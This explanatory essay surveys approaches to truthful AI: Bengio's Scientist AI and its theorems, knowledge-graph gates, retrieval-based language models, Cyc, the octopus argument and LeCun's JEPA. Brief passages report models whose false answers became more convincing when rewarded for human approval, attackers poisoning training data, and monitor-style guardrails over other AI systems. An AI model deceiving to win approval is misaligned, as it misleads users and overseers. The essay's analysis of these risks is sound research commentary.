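where y is the claim, x is the context of the question and Dₙ is the set of n rewritten records. P₀ is the prior, which covers possible models of how the world works and favours those with short descriptions. The predictor, Q, is a neural network that takes x and y and outputs its estimate of this probability. Its training penalty is zero only if it matches the posterior on every question.

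For harder questions, a second network called the Explainer generates hidden statements that might be relevant, much as a reasoning model writes intermediate steps. Q assigns each one a probability. The system can repeat this with several sets of statements and average the results.

### From a post to a probability

Suppose that on June 12, 2026, an account called GlasgowDad posts "Free prescriptions in Scotland end on 1 July!!!" The rewritten record would be:

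On June 12, 2026, the account GlasgowDad posted: "Free prescriptions in Scotland end on 1 July!!!"

Training has to account for the hidden statement "Free prescriptions in Scotland ended on July 1, 2026". The Explainer might add "GlasgowDad misread a story about England" and "GlasgowDad was joking".

Now suppose that the other records make this change 2% likely before the post. If the change is real, there is a 30% chance that an account like this would post about it. If it isn't, there is a 1% chance of the same post, because of a mistake or a joke. Bayes' rule gives

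(0.02 × 0.30) / (0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.38

The post therefore raises the probability from 2% to 38%. Another record shows that the Scottish government's website still listed prescriptions as free on July 2. If the chance of that listing is 1% with the change and 95% without it, the probability falls to about 0.6%.

A user could then ask, in the factual form, how likely it is that free prescriptions ended on July 1, and the answer is 0.6%. The user could also ask, in the communication form, how likely GlasgowDad is to say that they did, and the answer might be 60%. Fornasiere and colleagues think a public version could be safe if it accepted only factual questions and refused ones about how people or other agents behave.

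In a real system, the network would have to learn these percentages and how posts influence each other. If a second account copied GlasgowDad's post, a predictor that treated the copy as independent evidence would raise the 38% to 95%. Rewriting the posts as communication acts doesn't by itself show which ones are copies.

Bengio and colleagues suggest turning probabilities into statements by answering "true" when the probability is close enough to 1, "false" when it is close enough to 0, and "unknown" otherwise. With a cutoff of 1%, the system would label the claim about prescriptions "false".

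Kalai's unlisted birthday shows a limit of this rule. With no information, each date has a probability of 1/365, or about 0.3%. If someone asked about every date, the system would answer "false" 365 times and be wrong once. One error in 365 answers meets the graded goal but not the strict one, and the system still couldn't name the birthday.

### What the theorems say about truth

Bengio and colleagues prove that the share of users' questions on which the predictor is overconfident shrinks towards zero as training continues. They choose a tolerance ρ and call an estimate overconfident if it is within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 but the posterior is more than ρ away from the same end. With ρ = 0.1, for example, the predictor is overconfident if it gives a claim more than 95% when the posterior is below 90%.

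The proof is only a few lines long because Bengio and colleagues assume that the predictor gets closer and closer to the posterior on nearly all the questions users ask. Every failure requires a gap of more than ρ/2 between the two, so failures must become rare as the gaps close. Getting a real network to converge like this is the hard part, and the theorem assumes it happens.

A predictor that matched the posterior perfectly could still be wrong. For much of the 20th century, doctors blamed most stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, until research in the 1980s showed the importance of a bacterium. A predictor trained only on earlier records might have given the accepted explanation with high confidence. That answer would have been honest, because it reflected the probability the evidence supported, but not truthful. Bengio and colleagues accept that the posterior can be mistaken if the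 data are insufficient or the prior is bad. To show that the posterior approaches the truth where the truth can be deduced, they assume that the prior includes a correct model of the world and that the data become informative enough to identify what matters.

The paper's main theorem concerns dangerous predictors. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it would raise the odds of some specified harm above a set limit, even with a guardrail that withholds risky answers. The theorem groups predictors by their training penalty and states that

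P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share in any group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The bound holds because the dangerous share of each group is at most C × R after training, and the share across all groups can't exceed the largest share in any one group.

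Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor monitoring a mental-health chatbot would have to miss 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration and say that neither R nor C can be computed directly in practice.

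LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that this argument does not cover one-off honest mistakes. A single error is enough to produce a wrong birthday, so if that error has a 1% chance, the system gets the birthday wrong 1% of the time.

One condition behind the theorem, "consequence invariance", does matter for truth. It means that training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, such as a user's approval. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, rewarding models for human approval made their false answers more convincing. The Scientist AI would have no incentive to seek approval, because its training score depends only on how well it explains a fixed set of records.

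### Who decides what is established?

The people who design the rewriting process decide which records count as facts, and their mistakes could be hard to undo. Training treats every factual observation as certain, so a false one gets a posterior probability of 1, however many communication acts contradict it. Labeling a true claim as a communication act does less harm, because other evidence can still raise its probability. This is a good reason to treat records as communication acts by default.

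Facts are still hard to separate from what people say. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a factual observation, but also say that scientific theories should count as communication acts. A thermometer reading is easier to classify, though "the thermometer showed 21°C" is safer than "it was 21°C" because the thermometer may be broken. Bengio and colleagues expect rewriting the training data to introduce some errors, and recommend checking the data and abstaining more often where mistakes would be serious.

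Wording alone doesn't determine which form to use. People normally say they know something only if it is true, but *Belief in the Machine* (2024) points out exceptions such as "I knew Hillary Clinton would win the election". An automatic rewriter would also have to handle jokes, sarcasm and quotations inside quotations.

The training data records a moral claim such as "Torture is wrong" as something a particular source said, and people with different views of ethics can all accept that record. But if a user asks in the factual form whether torture is wrong, Bengio and colleagues don't guarantee that the answer will approach moral truth.

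Someone at Bengio's talk asked about attackers who plant false text in the training data. Attributing the text to its source should help, because a thousand fake posts would then be evidence mainly that someone wrote them. Attackers would have more reason to target the rewriting process or the databases used as trusted sources of measurements. Bengio and colleagues concede that their design doesn't rule out such attacks.

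### Can a network learn the posterior?

Calculating the posterior exactly is infeasible because just 300 true-or-false statements can combine in 2³⁰⁰ ways, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The Scientist AI therefore depends on the Explainer to find the few statements that matter. If the Explainer never generates the hypothesis that GlasgowDad confused Scotland with England, the predictor may give the post too much weight.

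Some evidence from a much simpler setting suggests that networks can learn this kind of inference. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) tested small versions of the type of network behind language models. The training data consisted of three-symbol sequences, with symbols representing two-valued variables in separate groups. The researchers withheld some sequences from certain groups to see whether the networks could apply what they had learned elsewhere. The networks tracked evidence about a hidden common cause, using a mechanism that worked across groups. This resembles inferring one fact from several reports, but real reports are much less uniform than these sequences.

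The hidden statement "X is true" might lose its intended meaning and come to mean "well-informed people would say X", which also explains most of what people write. Levinstein and Herrmann raised a similar objection to classifiers that look for truth inside existing models. Bengio and colleagues reply that the same statement has to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements, so a wrong meaning should explain the data less well.

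That reply is persuasive where there are plenty of measurements. But in history or psychology, where nearly all the evidence is what people said, the two meanings may fit it almost equally well. Bengio said in the 2025 talk that a drift in meaning couldn't be ruled out, and proposed tests that compare the predictor's meanings with those of an ordinary language model. Such tests could reveal a strange meaning, but they would be worse at detecting the meaning "what people would say", since an ordinary model may have the same fault.

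The predictor could also estimate how reliable its own answers are. A statement such as "The posterior probability of this claim is between 90% and 95%" is itself true or false, given the prior and the data, so a user can ask about it like any other claim. The system could then withhold answers whose probability ranges are wide. However, the same fallible network would estimate those ranges, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that neural networks "are never going to be perfect".

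The predictor may also contain knowledge that it doesn't report. Bengio claims only that, with enough data and computation, it wouldn't confidently assert a falsehood about something that can be deduced. It might still answer "unknown" about something it could have worked out. Withholding knowledge this way means the predictor answers fewer questions, but it doesn't violate the strict goal because it doesn't make any claim false.

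The design does less to make claims verifiable. The system can show the hidden statements it used, such as "GlasgowDad misread a story about England", which might give a reader something to look up. But the probabilities of those statements come from the same predictor as the answer, so they can't confirm that the answer is true. Someone in Glasgow would find a link to the Scottish government's page more useful than a probability of 0.6%.

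### What exists so far

The Scientist AI is still mostly a design. Bengio and colleagues say what the rewriting process must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it, and their paper contains no experiments. They don't want to start from an existing language model, so a full version would need its own pretraining. As a test that needs less compute, they suggest fine-tuning an existing model on rewritten data to see whether it becomes safer and more accurate.

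The experiment on LawZero's research page addresses a different question, showing that language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect when researchers blank out some of their activations or add random noise to them. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that LawZero had launched with $40 million from philanthropic backers and planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The first use will be as a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other AI systems. LawZero has not yet published results on factual questions, so there is no error rate to compare with those of today's chatbots.

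### Source labels and reliability settings

Developers can label training text without adding hidden variables or changing what the model predicts. *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (2022) added a document's topic before each of its sentences, so that a sentence beginning with "he" still showed whom it was about. This and a change to the training penalty made the model's text more factual, though the study found a trade-off between factuality and variety.

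In 2025 Tianyu Gao and colleagues labelled training text with its source by putting each web page's address before its text for most of pretraining. Their model, with 1.6 billion parameters, performed as well as an ordinary one while using 33% less data. Adding an address to the prompt could also steer the finished model. For example, the address of an invented quiz site improved its answers to general-knowledge questions.

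This shows both the promise and the weakness of source labels. The invented site had published nothing, so the model must have been responding to the kind of page its name suggested. Likewise, a prompt labelled as Wikipedia leads the model to predict what Wikipedia would say, which is often true but may be wrong or out of date. In the Scientist AI's terms, the prompt is still a question about a communication act.

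Models can also learn which labels to trust. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned language models on invented definitions, each marked with one of two arbitrary tags. Only the definitions with the first tag agreed with the rest of the training data. When the models later saw new definitions, they absorbed more of those with the reliable tag, though nobody had explained the tags. This supports Bengio's expectation that a model can learn how much weight to give different sources, at least when it has other evidence to test them against. It doesn't show that the model can tell when a usually reliable source is wrong.

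*Factuality on Demand* (2026) grades the reliability of answers instead of sources. The user sets the share of facts in a response that must be correct. To create training examples, the researchers removed the least certain details, but only as many as each target required. Suppose a biography contains ten facts, and the three least certain are false. A target of 80% requires removing two of them, which leaves seven correct facts out of eight, or 88%. Removing only one would leave seven out of nine, or 78%. A target of 100% requires removing all three.

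Models trained this way gave more information at a given level of factuality than the other methods tested. At the strictest setting, which targets 100% factuality, 23.6% of their responses contained only verified facts, while the other methods produced no such responses. More than three quarters of the responses still missed the target, because the setting only changes what the model tends to write. A separate check would still have to find those responses.

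## Explicit knowledge bases and models of the world

Checking a language model's responses requires reliable facts to compare them with. People can't read these facts directly from an ordinary model, because the same parameters store both its grammar and its factual knowledge. Some researchers therefore want to keep the language skills in the model and move the facts to an external database, where people can read and correct them.

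### A gate that consults a graph

One common kind of store is a knowledge graph, which records each fact as a triple: a subject, a relation and an object. "The Colorado River flows through Utah" becomes (Colorado River, flows through, Utah). Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle*, put a gate between a language model and its readers that lets through only what such a graph supports. It works like this:

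1. Software finds the part of the graph that relates to the question and gives it to the language model.
2. The model writes an answer.
3. A smaller model turns the claims in the answer into triples.
4. The gate looks for each triple in the graph and tests it against fixed rules, such as that a river's source must be higher than its mouth.
5. If every claim passes, the reader sees the answer. If any claim fails, the reader sees "I don't know".

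The main test used a graph of 118,047 triples about rivers in the United States, mostly from DBpedia, a database that draws on Wikipedia. On its own, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered 50.1% of the river questions correctly. Ordinary retrieval raised this to 89.5%, and the system with the gate got 89.1%. The gate helped on the remaining tenth of the questions. Ackermann and Emanuilov report that it let through no false answers, so the system must have abstained on these, while the ordinary retrieval system had no way to abstain. A smaller test on which philosophers influenced each other gave almost the same results.

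With κ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this would only just miss the graded goal. But the score was perfect largely because the researchers checked answers against the graph, and the gate blocks whatever isn't in it. They also assumed that software would turn every claim into the right triple. The test therefore shows that the graph supported the answers, not that they were true. A language model had filled in about 15% of the graph's attributes, and if one in ten of those were wrong, about 1.5% of all the attributes would be false. The gate also rejected only half of the claims that broke its rules, although it was designed to reject all of them.

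The gate checks one triple at a time, so it can't combine facts. If the graph records that one river flows into a second and the second into a third, the gate will still block the claim that water from the first reaches the third. Texas also has a Colorado River, and the gate has no way to clarify with the user which one they mean.

### Models that learn to look facts up

Ackermann and Emanuilov added their graph to a model that was already trained, so the model still stored facts in its parameters, including wrong ones. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried to keep specific facts out of the parameters from the start. In their example, a sentence says that Napoleon was born in Ajaccio on August 15, 1769. The model should learn from it that people are born on some date in some place, but it can look up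 Napoleon's date and town.

They had GPT-4o mark such facts in 1,000 documents, trained a smaller model to do the same, and ran it on about three billion tokens of Wikipedia. This produced 54.6 million triples and a copy of the text with a database query before each marked fact. They then changed the pretraining penalty to

penalty = −(sum of log p over all tokens except the looked-up facts)

Training doesn't penalize the model for failing to predict "1769", so there is little pressure on it to memorize the number. It still has to learn when to write a query and what to put in it. When someone uses the finished model, software runs each query and inserts the closest match into the text, and the model continues from there.

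The largest of these models, with 382 million parameters, had a FActScore of 31.9% on biographies. An ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text, scored 14.0%, and Llama 2 scored 34.0% with 18 times as many parameters. With the database switched off, the new model's score fell to 12.8%, so it was relying on the database. Even with the database on, about two thirds of the claims in its biographies lacked support. Zhao and colleagues point out that the database contains errors and that approximate matching can return the wrong entry.

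Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, replaced the triples with short pieces of text, each linked to its source document. To look something up, their model produces a special token rather than a written query, and the software uses the model's activations at that point to find the closest entry. The store they made from Wikipedia has about 240 million entries, far more than a small model could memorize. According to *KARLA* (2026), models can store about two bits per parameter, so a model with 360 million parameters could store about three bits per entry. By Guo and Li's formula, a model with three bits per fact accepts one falsehood in eight. This is only a rough estimate, since many entries repeat the same fact.

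Feldman and colleagues' best model, with 360 million parameters, scored 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. An ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text, scored 1.3%. They note that 21.7% is about level with GPT-4o mini and above Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the test is meant to measure what models know from memory. The score is impressive for such a small model, but if the model answered every question, nearly four in five of its answers were wrong. On a separate test about obscure subjects, most of its errors came from retrieving the wrong entry, and it rarely misused a correct one, so an auditor can at least see which entry caused an error.

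Bigger stores could make this worse. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) warns that as a store grows, the system has more entries to choose from for each query and is more likely to pick a wrong one. Feldman and colleagues saw little sign of this when they expanded their store to 2.2 billion entries. Their model's predictions became only slightly worse on simple encyclopedia articles and improved a lot on general web text.

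Some evidence also suggests that models should learn to search early. *Search From the Start* (2026) reports that models trained to search during pretraining kept their lead over models trained with equal computing power, even after both had further training in search. Other designs save parameters without making facts easier to check. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) added memory banks to small models and matched ordinary models twice their size, but these memories are learned numbers that nobody can read as statements.

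### Forty years of Cyc

These stores mostly hold the kind of facts found in an encyclopedia. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, argue that a trustworthy system also needs explicit common sense and a program that can reason from it. Cyc, which Lenat started in 1984, is the best-known attempt to build both.

Cyc's staff wrote tens of millions of rules by hand. To find missing rules, they looked for places where a writer relies on the reader's common sense. For example, if someone leads a horse into a barn while "its head" is still wet, "its" must refer to the horse, but if "its roof" is wet, "its" must refer to the barn. So Cyc needs rules that horses have heads and barns have roofs, which the staff would then try to generalize, for instance to "animals have heads".

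Cyc can infer that a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. It can derive this from the rules that a daughter is a child, people love their children, a first step is an accomplishment, an accomplishment by someone you love makes you happy, and happy people smile. It can show each inference and where each rule came from, which comes close to meeting the verifiability condition.

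But most of Cyc's rules are only true by default. Some people don't love their children, so the argument that the person is smiling is strong but isn't a proof. If an argument uses six rules that each hold 95% of the time, its conclusion is only guaranteed to be at least 70% likely, and Cyc often produces arguments with a hundred steps.

When arguments conflict, Cyc prefers the more specific one. Lenat and Marcus imagine Fred, who lives in the Spanish city of Vitoria. Most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, but if Cyc has a rule that most people in Vitoria speak mainly Basque, it will conclude that Fred probably does too. In reality, most people in Vitoria speak mainly Spanish, so the rule would lead Cyc from a correct conclusion to a wrong one, and Cyc would still give a full explanation for it.

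Lenat and Marcus propose several ways to combine Cyc with language models. Cyc could reject false statements, generate true ones for training, or look for a chain of reasoning that supports a model's answer. Language models could also translate ordinary text into Cyc's formal language. When the Cyc team asked GPT-3 to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, it produced a translation in which the date touched the object. Today's models would surely do better. Lenat and Marcus give no measurements of how truthful a combined system would be.

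Cyc took $200 million and 2,000 person-years to produce about 30 million assertions, according to Liu (2025) in *Obituary for Cyc*, which concludes that the project failed. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc had little influence outside its company partly because it was a closed system. The secrecy also makes it hard to judge whether Cyc's answers were more reliable than a language model's.

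### What a store costs

Language models can extract facts automatically, so building a knowledge base no longer takes decades of handwork, but they also introduce errors. *Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models* (2026) describes a graph of AI models used to simulate atoms. Automatic rules flagged one entry that was missing a model's training dataset, and a language model then added it. Such a rule can detect a missing dataset, but if the language model fills in the wrong one, the entry will still pass.

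A single fact in a store is easy to update. Zhao and colleagues deleted entries about fictional authors, and their model stopped recalling those facts without being retrained. But someone has to notice that a fact has changed and find all the other entries it affects. When a country gets a new prime minister, the entries for the office, the old prime minister's job and perhaps most of the cabinet have to change. Cyc reduces this problem by attaching statements to contexts, such as a particular year, so an old statement can stay in the store and remain true for the period it describes.

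Some facts are also hard to fit into triples. Lenat and Marcus compare "Every Swede has a king" with "Every Swede has a mother". Both look like (Swede, has, …), but all Swedes share one king and they don't share one mother. In logic, the difference is the order of two symbols:

∃x ∀y (x is y's king)

∀y ∃x (x is y's mother)

The first line means that there is one x for all Swedes y, and the second that each y has some x, which may differ from one Swede to another. Cyc's language can express this distinction, as well as statements about what one person thinks another believes, but reasoning in it is slow. Cyc's general theorem prover ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row, so Lenat's team turned it off and relied on over 1,100 specialized reasoning programs.

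Feldman and colleagues avoid the problem by storing ordinary text, which can express nearly anything. But checking a claim against text takes another model, which can make mistakes. It seems hard to build a store that holds most of what people want to know and also makes claims easy to check automatically.

No system of this kind has yet answered open-ended questions more reliably than the best language models. The gate worked on two narrow subjects, rivers and philosophers. Feldman's model answered about a fifth of SimpleQA Verified correctly, while the leading models do far better on the original SimpleQA, especially with web search, partly because Feldman's model is tiny. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) tested models with up to three billion parameters and found that the larger, more heavily trained ones gained more accuracy from retrieval, so the benefit may well persist in bigger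 models. Chatbots that search the web already keep some of their knowledge outside the model, but they have no gate to stop them from contradicting it.

### The octopus argument

All of these stores get their facts from people, mostly through text. A different line of criticism holds that a system can't learn about the world from text alone, however well it organizes the facts. The best-known version comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, and has four parts:

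1. Meaning is a relation between the form of language, such as marks on a page, and something outside language, namely what a speaker intends to communicate.
2. A language model's training data contains only form.
3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information to learn this relation, no matter how much of it there is.
4. So a model that learns only to predict text can't learn meaning.

To illustrate this, Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies, and one day it cuts the cable and takes B's place. The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a new coconut catapult, it can get by with "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to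 make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't help.

Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots can give sensible advice about bears, which shows that training on text can make a model much more capable than the story suggests. This doesn't refute the argument, because the chatbots were trained on survival guides, while the octopus had only two people's messages.

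The second premise no longer describes the leading models. Developers train many of them on captioned pictures and reward them when their programs run correctly. Bender and Koller accept that such data could teach some meaning. They concede that a large collection of program code could too, because it includes tests that pair inputs with expected outputs, provided the learner can recognize them as tests.

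The third premise is harder to assess, but experiments have weakened it. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the board. A small classifier could then read the state of nearly every square from the model's activations. When the researchers changed those activations to represent a different position, the model predicted moves legal in the new position. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark estimated the latitude and longitude of places from Llama 2's activations as it processed the places' names.

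These maps can be unreliable. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on taxi directions in New York. It nearly always gave valid routes, but the street map implied by its answers contained impossible roads. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67%. In 2025 Vafa and colleagues found that a model trained on planetary orbits predicted orbits well without having learned Newton's law of gravity. A model can therefore do well on ordinary questions while relying on a map that fails when something changes.

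A system can write true, verifiable sentences without understanding them. A reader who knows what "Madrid" and "west" refer to can check "Madrid is west of Rome" whether or not the system understands those words. Bender and Koller could reply that a model with a perfect map of Othello still doesn't understand what a wooden board is. They may be right, but this is only an objection if a system without meaning can't reliably produce true sentences, and calculators are a counterexample. Bender and Koller themselves warn against confusing what a speaker intends with what is true, since speakers can be mistaken or lie.

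The argument is stronger for facts that nobody has written down. The octopus can't know whether it is raining on the island until someone mentions it. Similarly, a text-only model can't learn this morning's news from older text, no matter how much it is trained on.

### Predicting states instead of words

Bengio's Scientist AI would infer the state of the world from records of what people said, whereas Yann LeCun wants AI systems to learn about the world from video and other sensor data. LeCun argues that errors accumulate from token to token. He also objects that a system that generates data has to predict every detail of it. In slides from an April 2026 lecture (French Tech Journal, 2026), he says that models built on tokens "simply do not work" for noisy, continuous data such as video.

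Suppose a robot pushes a cup off a table. A model that predicts the next video frame has to predict every reflection on the cup and every leaf moving outside the window. LeCun's alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), turns each scene into a list of numbers and predicts only the next list. If x is the scene now, a is the robot's action and y is the scene afterward, training reduces

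error = |P(E(x), a) − E(y)|²

where E is the network that turns a scene into numbers and P is the predictor. E can leave out the leaves, because nothing requires the system to redraw them.

This creates a problem that researchers call collapse. If E gives the same list for every scene, P can always predict it and the error is zero, but the system has learned nothing. LeCun's group prevents this in several ways, such as adding a term to the training objective that keeps the lists informative. French Tech Journal's *V-JEPA 2.1* still describes building these systems as "notoriously fragile", and presents LeWorldModel, from LeCun's team, as a possible improvement.

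The group's main results are about video and robots. In 2025 LeCun and colleagues at Meta released V-JEPA 2, which learned from over a million hours of video and then from 62 hours of robot data. It could plan the movements of robot arms in laboratories it had not seen, and it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in about 65% to 80% of attempts. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs in Paris, has raised $1.03 billion, according to IBM. Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong* reports that the company wants its world models to power machines such as drones and robotaxis.

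VL-JEPA, which LeCun and colleagues published in December 2025, is the closest these systems have come to making factual statements. It predicts a numerical representation of an answer instead of its words. On four sets of questions about images, it did about as well as some established vision-language models from 2023. The group has not shown that any of its systems answers open-ended factual questions more reliably than the leading language models.

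A good world model could still help with some claims. It might predict that a cup will fall, and a camera could then confirm it. It is much less likely to help with names and dates. JEPA saves effort by leaving out details it can't predict, such as a stranger's birthday, so a system built on it would still need to look up Kalai's.
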